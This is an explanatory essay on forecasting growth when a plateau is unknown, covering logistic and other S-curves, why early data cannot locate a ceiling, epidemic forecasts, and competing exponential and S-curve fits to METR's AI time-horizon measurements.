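# Forecasting AI capability when the plateau is unknown: growth curves, metrics and success thresholds

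## Growth curves, plateaus and the choices a forecaster makes

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of a quantity and extends it to estimate when the quantity will reach a given level. Demographers apply the method to populations and engineers to computer chips. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it to estimate when AI systems will be able to do particular kinds of work. A well-known weakness of the method is that all growth eventually levels off, but measurements taken during the rise seldom show where. A forecaster therefore has to assume something about the plateau, even if only that it is too far off to matter.

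### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every unit of time. Its doubling time is therefore constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2, 4 and 8 in the first three years and 1,024 after ten. For slow growth, dividing 70 by the annual percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years, so a quantity growing at 7% a year doubles in about ten years.

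On an ordinary chart, this series looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. Forecasters usually prefer a logarithmic axis, which gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend, but large errors look small. On a logarithmic axis running from 1 to 1,000, a forecast that is twice the true value sits only a tenth of the chart's height above it, although it is off by a whole doubling time.

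The best-known model of growth that runs out comes from the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst, who published it in 1838 as a description of populations:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the quantity at time t, and dN/dt is the speed at which it changes. The constant r is the rate at which N would grow if nothing slowed it, and K is the ceiling that N approaches but does not pass. The bracket lowers the percentage growth rate as N rises. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is approximately exponential, with dN/dt ≈ rN. The percentage growth rate falls to half of r when N reaches half of K, and to a tenth of r when N reaches nine tenths of K.

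Multiplying out the right-hand side gives rN − rN²/K. Plotted against N, this is an upside-down parabola that equals zero at N = 0 and N = K, so its peak is midway, at N = K/2. Yearly gains therefore increase until N reaches half the ceiling, which is the growth curve's inflection point, and shrink after that.

The table shows the doubling series next to a logistic curve that has the same starting value, the same initial rate (r = 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2) and a ceiling of 100.

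| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 14.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 15.7 |
| 9 | 512 | 83.8 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 7.4 |

For three years the two columns differ by less than a tenth, which is within the measurement error of many real series. By year 10 the exponential is eleven times as high as the logistic curve. The logistic curve makes its biggest yearly gain in year 7, as it passes 50. On a logarithmic axis, it starts as a nearly straight line and bends over gradually, so it does not look like an S and nothing on the chart marks the inflection point.

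### Other S-curves, temporary stalls and runaway growth

The logistic curve is one of many S-curves, or sigmoids, which *Application of the Richards function to serum antibody titration* defines as rising curves that level off at both ends and have a single inflection point. *Relationship between Modelling Accuracy and Inflection Point Attributes of Several Equations*, which compares curves for the trunk diameters of trees, puts that point at 50% of the ceiling for the logistic curve and at about 37% for the Gompertz curve, which approaches its ceiling more slowly. Both are special cases of the Richards model, which *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* applies to tumours. The Richards model replaces N/K in the logistic equation's brake with (N/K) raised to a power β. It gives the logistic curve when β is 1 and approaches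 the Gompertz curve as β shrinks towards zero.

The choice of growth curve matters to a forecaster even after the inflection point has passed. If yearly gains clearly peaked when the quantity was at 40, someone who assumes a logistic curve will infer a ceiling of 80, while someone who assumes a Gompertz curve will infer about 109.

A plateau, the stretch where growth has nearly stopped, is also weaker evidence than it looks. It is a pattern in the data, whereas a ceiling is a claim about the process that produces the data, and that process can change. In the table's logistic example, the quantity reaches 91 in year 10, when its growth rate has fallen to 9% of r. If an invention then raised the ceiling from 100 to 1,000, the growth rate would jump back to 91% of r, and a chart of the whole episode would show one S-curve stacked on another. Someone looking at the chart in year 10 might have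 mistaken the plateau for the end of growth.

Growth can also be faster than exponential. The percentage growth rate then rises, doubling times shrink, and the line on a logarithmic axis curves upward. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the doubling times 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … add up to five years, so the formula passes every finite level before year 5. No real quantity can do that, so such a curve has to break down sooner than an exponential does, but it can still describe a stretch of data well. Early on, it is hard to distinguish from the two slower kinds of growth, because all three curve upward on an ordinary chart.

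### The time horizon

Much of the current dispute over AI trends is about the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is the time skilled humans typically take.

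To compute it, they assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that range from about a second of human work to 30 hours. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts became each task's length. (For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.) AI systems then tried each task about eight times. For each system the researchers fitted the formula

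p = σ(β(log h − log t))

in which p is the system's chance of completing a task, t is the task's length in human time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. The numbers h and β come out of the fit, and this β has nothing to do with the one in the Richards model: it sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Asking instead for the task length at which p is 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter.

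Here the logistic function describes how a system's probability of success changes with task length, rather than growth over time as in Verhulst's work. Its ceiling of 1 is only the maximum possible probability, so it doesn't show whether time horizons will level off. That question arises when researchers plot the horizons of successive systems against their release dates. Kwa and colleagues found a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with horizons doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

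A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long a system works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on which the institute posts its measurements, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

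### Curve, metric and threshold

Anyone who forecasts AI capability by extending a growth curve must choose the curve, a metric to stand in for capability, and a success threshold, which is the value of the metric at which the capability will count as achieved. The data partly constrain the choice of curve. They constrain the metric and threshold much less, because those depend on what the forecaster wants to know.

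The choice of growth curve can change a forecast substantially. In a note for METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors discusses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that predicts when AI will automate the work of programmers. A single parameter sets how far growth in time horizons will outpace an exponential. Varying it moves the predicted date between 2028 and 2050, and he says there is little data for estimating it.

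The same note reports that time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Time horizons are also an uneven measure within software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on a logarithmic axis.

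The choice of tasks matters too. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the AI-made designs useful. Naam, a critic of the measure, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, two metrics with nearly the same name differ in growth rate as well as level.

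The threshold is usually the least discussed of the three. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours. With a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of one working year, twelve times as long, would come about two years later. Their metric also uses a 50% success rate, which is too low for some purposes. According to the METR note, some tasks, where errors are costly or hard to detect, need success rates of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

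An invented example shows how the three choices affect a forecast made from the same data. A hotel tests a cleaning robot and counts the rooms it cleans between calls for human help. The yearly averages are 1, 2, 4 and 8, as in the exponential column of the first table. It is now year 3, and the manager wants to know when the robot will clean all 80 rooms between calls. Extending the exponential gives year 6.3. The next table changes one choice at a time.

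| What changes | New assumption | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Exponential, all calls for help, 80 rooms | Year 6.3 |
| Curve | Logistic with a ceiling of 100 | Year 8.6 |
| Curve | Logistic with a ceiling of 70 | Never |
| Curve | Each doubling from now on 20% quicker than the last | Year 5.1 |
| Metric | Only calls that bring a human to the room, one in four | Year 4.3 |
| Threshold | 800 rooms, or ten full rounds of the hotel | Year 9.6 |

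The manager and the robot's maker could agree on every number in the logbook and still make forecasts that differ by five years. The maker might well prefer to count only the calls that bring someone upstairs, while the manager, who also pays for remote help, would have a reason to count them all.

The choice of curve also affects how much the choice of threshold matters. On the exponential, raising the threshold from 80 rooms to 95 delays the forecast date by three months. On the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, the same change delays it by more than two years, because the curve is flattening over those last 15 rooms. The robot never reaches a threshold of 800 on that curve. So a forecaster who is unsure of the ceiling needs to settle the threshold at the start, at least where the two might be close together.

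Self-driving cars are a useful case for studying these choices. Companies and commentators have made many public forecasts with target dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. There are also several competing measures of progress.

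## Why early data do not show where growth will stop

In the logistic equation, the ceiling K affects growth only through the factor 1 − N/K, where N is the current level. When N is 1% of K, it still grows at 99% of the rate it would have with no ceiling, so a forecaster has hardly any slowdown from which to infer K.

### How small the early difference is

Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and that r is 0.7 a year. The solution of the logistic equation is then

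N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

The table compares this curve, for two ceilings, with the pure exponential e^(rt).

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 3.93 | 4.04 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| 6 | 40 | 63 | 67 |
| 8 | 73 | 213 | 270 |
| 10 | 92 | 523 | 1,097 |

Dividing the exponential by the logistic curve gives 1 + (e^(rt) − 1)/K. In year 3, the exponential is about 7% above the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and 0.7% above the one with a ceiling of 1,000. By year 10, it is twelve times as high as the first logistic curve and twice as high as the second.

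Suppose each measurement can be 10% off in either direction. In year 3, a true value of 7.6 could produce any reading from 6.9 to 8.4, a range that includes the true values for the other two cases. Repeated measurement helps if the errors are independent, because averaging n readings divides the typical error by √n. If the typical error is 10%, eight or nine readings in year 3 would be enough to tell a ceiling of 100 from no ceiling with reasonable confidence, but a ceiling of 1,000 would require almost 800.

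Those counts assume that the forecaster knows r exactly. In practice the forecaster has to estimate r from the same data, and a slightly lower r can affect early growth in nearly the same way as a ceiling. An exponential with r = 0.677 stays within 2% of the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 through year 3, but it reaches about 870 in year 10, when the logistic curve is at 92.

Errors in real series are often not independent. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) recalls returning to a series on AIDS in the United States after ten years and finding that some of the old figures had changed by up to 80%. Such a revision probably moves many readings in the same direction, so collecting more of them would not have averaged out the error.

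With no error at all, the problem disappears, at least on paper. A logistic curve has three unknowns (the starting value, r and K), so three exact readings determine it. If the readings are equally spaced and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are their reciprocals, then

1/K = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

This formula returns a ceiling of 100 when applied to the exact values for years 1, 2 and 3 in the ceiling-100 column. If the third reading is 1% too high, the inferred ceiling more than doubles. If it is 2% too high, no ceiling fits. If it is 10% too low, the inferred ceiling is 16. Errors of up to 10% in this one reading can therefore produce any ceiling from 16 to infinity.

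### Brakes that come on late

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that noise is only part of the problem. Three exact data points determine a logistic curve, but the forecaster doesn't know whether the curve is logistic or some other S-curve.

His argument concerns the bracket, which he calls the dampening term. In an epidemic, 1 − N/K is easy to justify if everyone has the same number of friends, drawn at random from the whole population, and meets them equally often. Once half the population has caught the disease, half of the friends an infected person meets can no longer catch it, so the growth rate is half what it was at the start. But people have different numbers of friends, those friends tend to know one another, and people change their behaviour during an epidemic. With more realistic assumptions, the dampening term could take many other forms.

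Armstrong plotted five possibilities, all with the same value and the same slope at the start:

- the standard logistic term
- a term that is weaker than the logistic one early on
- a term that is stronger early on
- a term that is absent at first and switches on later
- no dampening at all, which gives a pure exponential

The curves soon spread far apart. The fourth and fifth are identical until the late brake switches on, so no measurement before then, however precise, could distinguish them.

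Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, turn this into a general result. They write growth as

dN/dt = r · H(N) · N

where H is any dampening term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. One of their examples is H = min(1, 2 − 2N/K), which stays at exactly 1 until N reaches half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line. With a starting value of 1 and r = 0.7, a quantity with a ceiling of 100 then grows as a pure exponential until it reaches 50, in the middle of year 6, and is practically at its ceiling by year 10. With a ceiling of 1,000, it grows exponentially until late in year 9 and stands at about 828 in year 10. For the first five years, both series are the same as one with no ceiling, to every decimal place.

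Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when different values of its parameters would produce the same data. For this family of curves, the ceiling is unidentifiable from any amount of data below half its value. The paper acknowledges that it is crude to assume growth starts to slow abruptly at a single point. If growth slows gradually, early data contain some trace of the slowdown, though perhaps one too faint to use.

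A limit that takes effect only late is plausible when different causes limit early and late growth. Armstrong's example is the spread of a new technology. Marketing theory divides its buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The inflection point comes between the early and late majority, and the ceiling is the total number of buyers in all five groups. Early sales figures come only from innovators and early adopters. If the other groups decide differently, those figures contain no information about when growth will slow or where it will stop.

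Sandberg and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated epidemic. They split a population into groups of 10% and 90%, and set each group's immunity level and incubation period separately. In one version, both groups became infectious after a day. In the other, one group took ten days, and the immunity levels differed too. The two case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then separated widely, so a forecast based on those 18 days should have been the same for both epidemics.

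Even data that reach the inflection point do not determine the ceiling, as with the logistic and Gompertz curves. The paper includes curves that coincide up to that point and then slow at different rates, because H falls more steeply on some than on others. If the inflection point is at 50, the slopes used in the paper give ceilings from 67 to 100.

### How much of the curve a fit needs

If the growth really is logistic, simulation can show how much data a forecaster needs. In the best-known study, Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, made some 35,000 fits to simulated data. They varied the size of the measurement errors and the length of the historical record, and compiled tables of the resulting error in each parameter. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than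 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence level as 95%.)

In the example above, the data must run to the middle of year 7 to cover half of the curve if the ceiling is 100, and almost to year 10 if it is 1,000. A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling therefore can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve, which makes the rule difficult to apply when it would be most useful. The fit is an unreliable way to check, because Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current value. With such an estimate, the data would appear to cover half of the curve even when they don't.

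Modis, who defends the use of S-curves, reports a similar bias. He writes that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the constraints of the fit allow, and that noisier data make the bias worse. He recommends fitting the same series several times with different weights on the data points, then keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he points out that this was within the margin of error in his tables. He also argues that logistic growth has the force of a natural law wherever something that multiplies competes for a limited resource. That may justify using the curve where both conditions hold, but a forecaster has to establish them independently of the early data, which many different S-curves would fit equally well.

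Sandberg and colleagues ran a smaller test. They sampled five points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all before the inflection point and the last at about 27% of the ceiling. They added a random error to each point, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the true values of the first three points. They then estimated the ceiling, and repeated the process 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the researchers supplied the true growth rate.

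These averages look better than a forecaster should expect. The researchers assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the true value, 1, is the midpoint of that range. With data this weak, that assumption pulls the estimate towards the right answer. The researchers also warn that the estimate from any single trial is much less certain than the average of 500 trials.

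Logistic curves fitted to early data also tend to place the inflection point too early. When the same researchers fitted them to a simulated epidemic day by day, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the day of each forecast until the real one arrived around day 20. They see a similar pattern in forecasts of peak oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production was still rising when the paper was written. Not all of those forecasts came from fitted S-curves, so they are only partial evidence about the method.

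### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemics are a good test of these results because the outcome is known within months. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tried to forecast the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, healthy people move into and out of confinement, and those who are not confined can catch the disease. If enough people stay confined, active cases peak and then fall. Below that threshold, growth slows but remains exponential until few people are left to infect.

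Growth in cases slows either way. With one set of values the researchers used, cases at first double every 1.7 days. Under confinement the doubling time lengthens to about a month, but cases keep growing. Someone watching the growth rate fall by about 95% could easily conclude that the peak was near.

The researchers fitted the model to official figures up to 29 March 2020, using a Bayesian method that returns a range of parameter values weighted by how well they agree with the data. The model matched the past closely, but confinement brought the epidemic to a peak in only 26% of the predicted outcomes. In the other 74%, it only slowed the growth. The real peak came around 18 April. That doesn't show the forecast was wrong, since Spain tightened its restrictions on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

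The end date of the epidemic remained uncertain even with data from after the peak. With figures up to 9 May, forecasts of when active cases would fall below 1,000 were spread over about three months, centred on the end of October.

Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data, which they generated from the model using parameter values at which confinement fails. The predicted outcomes still varied widely, and confinement succeeded in 3% of them. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. They attribute this to exponential growth, which magnifies small differences in the parameters, so forecasts are reliable only a short way ahead. Chance adds further error. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* examines simple outbreak models and finds that an outbreak's final size is often highly uncertain even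 if the forecaster knows every parameter.

Studies of other diseases also suggest that an outbreak's final size becomes clear only after the turning point has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* covers the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which had three turning points, the last on 24 May. The method could detect them five to ten days after they happened. With data up to 25 May, it estimated that the outbreak's second phase would end with 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and in early June it settled at about 249, just outside the original range. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* likewise found that estimates of the final size of the Zika outbreak in Brazil converged once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

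Several teams forecast final totals for COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020) estimated in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* that the United States would have 1,760,569 cases in all, but they cautioned that forecasts from early data are often misleading. Sandberg and colleagues list this estimate among the forecasts that proved too optimistic. They also cite a July 2020 paper that predicted 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high.

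Some forecasts have succeeded. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes a forecast, completed on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the turning point on 13 April. Three days is within the short range that Castro and colleagues consider predictable, so this case is only weak evidence against their conclusion.

### Whether to draw the bend anyway

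If forecasters can't locate the ceiling from early data, they can either leave it out of the model or guess where it is. People who build and read growth models disagree about which is better.

Those who want forecasts to include the slowdown point out that no growth lasts forever, so a pure exponential is certain to be wrong eventually. A forecaster who states an explicit ceiling may be wrong too, but others can check and correct that definite claim. Advocates of including the slowdown also reject the defence that an exponential isn't meant to describe the distant future. An investor who never considers a market crash still loses money in one, and readers who see a line rising off the edge of a chart may well make decisions as if it would continue. They think a forecaster who believes the ceiling is too far away to matter should say so and give a reason.

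Defenders of exponential forecasts reply that every model is an approximation with a limited range. Engineers treat the force of a spring as proportional to its stretch, and for small stretches they can use this formula without modeling the point where the spring breaks. A forecaster can likewise extend an exponential for a few years and end the chart there. Forecasters who add a bend without evidence for its position have to choose a dampening term arbitrarily and fit it to noise. They tend to put the present near the midpoint of the curve, when it may be at 1% of the ceiling. Even the S-shape is a guess, since some growth stops abruptly, or overshoots and then declines.

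The comparison with a spring is imperfect because a spring in ordinary use stays within the range where its formula works, whereas exponential growth quickly carries a quantity out of that range. With r = 0.7 per year and a starting value of 1, the exponential stays within 10% of a logistic curve for 3.4 years if the ceiling is 100, 6.6 years if it is 1,000, and 9.9 years if it is 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds only about 3.3 years. A forecaster who is sure that the ceiling is very far above the present value can therefore still be wrong to assume that growth will take a long time to reach it.

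To compare the two mistakes in the same example, suppose that two forecasters in year 4 know the current value and growth rate exactly. One extends the exponential. The other assumes that the inflection point is now, and so draws a logistic curve with a ceiling at twice the current value.

| True ceiling | Forecast for | Actual value | Exponential | Inflection point now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Year 6 | 40 | 47 | 26 |
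| 100 | Year 10 | 92 | 522 | 28 |
| 1,000 | Year 6 | 63 | 64 | 30 |
| 1,000 | Year 10 | 523 | 1,009 | 32 |

Two years ahead, the exponential forecast is closer than the curve with the badly placed bend, whether the ceiling is 100 or 1,000. Six years ahead, if the ceiling is 100, the exponential is nearly six times too high and has the larger error. If the ceiling is 1,000, the exponential is about two times too high and the curve with the bend is 16 times too low.

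Defenders of the exponential are right about short forecasts, and also right that guessing when growth will slow can make a forecast worse than assuming no slowdown. But as their opponents argue, long forecasts depend on the ceiling, and a forecaster who leaves it out is assuming that it is too high to matter before the forecast date.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest using the ceiling from an early fit as a bound rather than an estimate. They would treat it as a lower bound if there is reason to think that dampening grows at least in proportion to the quantity, and as an upper bound if dampening might be strong from the beginning. Choosing between the two requires some knowledge of what is slowing the growth, which cannot be read from the fitted curve.

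## Exponential and S-shaped fits to the same AI measurements

METR's time-horizon series is the best-known case of this problem in AI. METR's researchers fitted an exponential curve to the series and extended it for several years. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to the same measurements and found that growth had already passed its inflection point. Newer AI models now make it possible to check both fits.

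### METR's straight line

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to o3 in April 2025. Over those six years the 50% time horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes. They then fitted

log h = a + b·d

where h is a model's horizon and d is its release date. The slope b determines the doubling time, which came out at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. At that rate, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year.

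Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential pattern comes from the data and is not built into the method. They criticise other aspects of the measure but do not challenge this pattern.

Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. If tasks of a given length are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, which raises the whole line but barely changes its slope. An error in the slope would affect a forecast far more. In their example, which starts from a horizon of 39 minutes, halving that horizon delays a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

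The line fits closely, with an R² (the share of the variation in the logarithms that it accounts for) of at least 0.96 in every version of the analysis. Critics quote a figure of 0.98. The researchers also tried a straight line on an ordinary axis and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and both fitted poorly. They avoided curves with more parameters because a flexible curve would probably fit the noise in only 12 points. They consider it practically impossible to predict a logistic curve's plateau before horizons show any sign of levelling off. They therefore chose the exponential because it is simple and fits closely, but they did not rule out a ceiling.

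The long-run line, extended forward, reaches a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That horizon could come sooner, because growth seems to have sped up in 2024. The horizon of o3 was well above the line, and chance would not easily explain the gap (p = 0.006).

How much growth sped up is harder to estimate. An earlier version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave a doubling time of 212 days for the whole period and 104 days for models from 2024 alone. The current version gives 207 and 143 days, so the estimate based on a few recent models changed by more than a third, while the long-run estimate hardly changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which expanded the test to 228 tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

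Part of the speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale. GPT-4o's horizon was 9 minutes in May 2024, and o1's was 39 minutes that December. Most of that rise lies between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length. This can't explain why growth stayed fast once horizons passed 30 minutes.

### An S-curve past its midpoint

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the horizons of 15 frontier models from METR's public data. The last was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025. They fitted the curve

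h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

in which σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. They object that METR compared the exponential with few alternatives and, in their reading, dismissed the S-curve because its inflection point appeared to be far in the future.

METR's high R² is weak evidence against an S-curve, because almost anything that keeps rising on a logarithmic axis will produce a high R². For example, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of yearly values from the previous section's logistic curve (ceiling 100, r = 0.7), from year 0 to year 7, has an R² of 0.99, even though the curve has passed its inflection point by then. Ge and colleagues also note that horizons from September 2024 onwards lie close to a straight line on an ordinary axis, as they would near the middle of an S-curve.

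Their second model gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It treats a system's capability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which developers improve mainly by training larger models on more data. The other is reasoning, where further training teaches the model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this kind of training in September 2024. The formula is

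h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where b and r are logistic curves for the base model and for reasoning, and r counts only for models with reasoning training. The fit put the inflection point for base models on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026, which was then still four months away.

Ge and colleagues interpret this as one source of growth replacing another. Larger models and more data drove growth until they became too expensive, and then reasoning became the main driver. New technologies tend to improve fastest soon after their introduction, so the rapid gains from reasoning may not last. On a chart of total capability, growth from successive technologies could look like a single exponential.

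They prove a theorem about a simplified version of this model. Suppose that capability is the product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α units of time apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

The theorem requires α to be at least 2. Long before its inflection point, each factor grows approximately as eˣ, so together they grow approximately as e^(kx). After its inflection point, a factor levels off near 1 and adds almost no further growth. The exponential growth rate therefore starts near k and falls by about 1 each time a technology levels off. With three technologies spaced four units apart, the rate is about 3 at x = 0, 2 at x = 6, 1 at x = 10 and almost 0 at x = 16. After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

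If this describes AI, growth continues only as long as breakthroughs do. Ge and colleagues read METR's extrapolation as an implicit prediction that breakthroughs will continue. They find that reasonable after a decade of frequent breakthroughs, though nothing guarantees it. The forecast then depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, which they say can be judged only with knowledge of the field.

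Someone who trusts METR's trend line could agree with most of this. The line covers six years that include the shift from larger base models to reasoning. Extending it therefore assumes only that advances of this size will keep arriving about as often as before.

The theorem also doesn't make a plateau more likely, because it assumes a fixed number of technologies, each with a ceiling, and a plateau follows directly from that. It doesn't match the speed-up since 2024 either, because the percentage growth rate in its formula can only fall. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can speed up because the "1 +" in the second bracket lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and then raise the growth rate for a while. The theorem therefore applies to a simpler model than the one behind their forecast.

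The paper later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The new title is firmer, but the abstract's stated goal is still to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to provide a rigorous forecast. The paper also calls for better methods of evaluating AI forecasts.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

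To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues calculated how far each one was from the measured horizons, squared the misses and averaged them.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in minutes | 27.37 |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | Probability of the task results | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 339.93 |
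| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | Probability of the task results | 511.80 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,874.67 |

The square roots of 27 and 340 are about 5 and 18, so the single S-curve typically missed by 5 minutes and METR's exponential by 18. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

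Squared errors measured in minutes and in logarithms give very different weights to the same miss. Suppose a curve puts GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of 2, a tenfold error. The miss is 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared. If the curve puts GPT-5's horizon 10% above its measured 137 minutes, the miss is 13.7 minutes, or 188 when squared. In minutes, the GPT-5 miss therefore counts about 2,000 times as much as the GPT-2 miss. In logarithms, the GPT-2 miss counts almost 600 times as much as the GPT-5 one. A curve fitted in minutes therefore has to follow the latest models closely but can be far off, in percentage terms, for the early ones.

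The last row of the table shows that the score can be misleading. Setting γ₂ close to zero removes the reasoning term and turns the product of two exponentials into a single exponential like METR's, so the more flexible model could have scored about 340. It scored 2,875 because the researchers fitted it to the results on individual tasks but graded it on minutes. Its poor score is weak evidence about whether base models and reasoning grow exponentially.

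Logarithms are the more natural choice for time horizons, because the uncertainty in each one is roughly proportional to its size. There is something to be said for minutes, though. A forecaster has good reason to care more about GPT-5 than about GPT-2, whose horizon comes entirely from tasks of under a minute. (METR could not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks and assumed that it would fail them all.)

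But weighting recent models so heavily makes the result depend on very few of them. Only three of the 15 models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max) came out after the fitted inflection point. A single miss of 71 minutes would be enough to produce the exponential's entire score. The fitted inflection point is also close to the end of the data, where early S-curve fits tend to put it.

Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They say the comparison is unfair because the fitting procedures had different targets, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. All the errors are also in-sample, meaning that the researchers measured them on the same data they used for fitting. They write that more data should decide which models forecast better.

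### The implied ceiling and later models

An out-of-sample test compares a fitted curve with data that were not used to fit it. According to the single S-curve, horizons will stay below a ceiling, and their absolute gains have been shrinking since June 2025. An out-of-sample test can examine both claims.

The ceiling can be estimated roughly from Ge and colleagues' other figures, though their text doesn't state it. On a logistic curve, the ceiling is twice the value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point, and METR estimated its horizon at the time as 137 minutes. If the curve passes through that reading, its value at the inflection point was below 137 minutes, so the ceiling is below 274 minutes, or about 4.6 hours.

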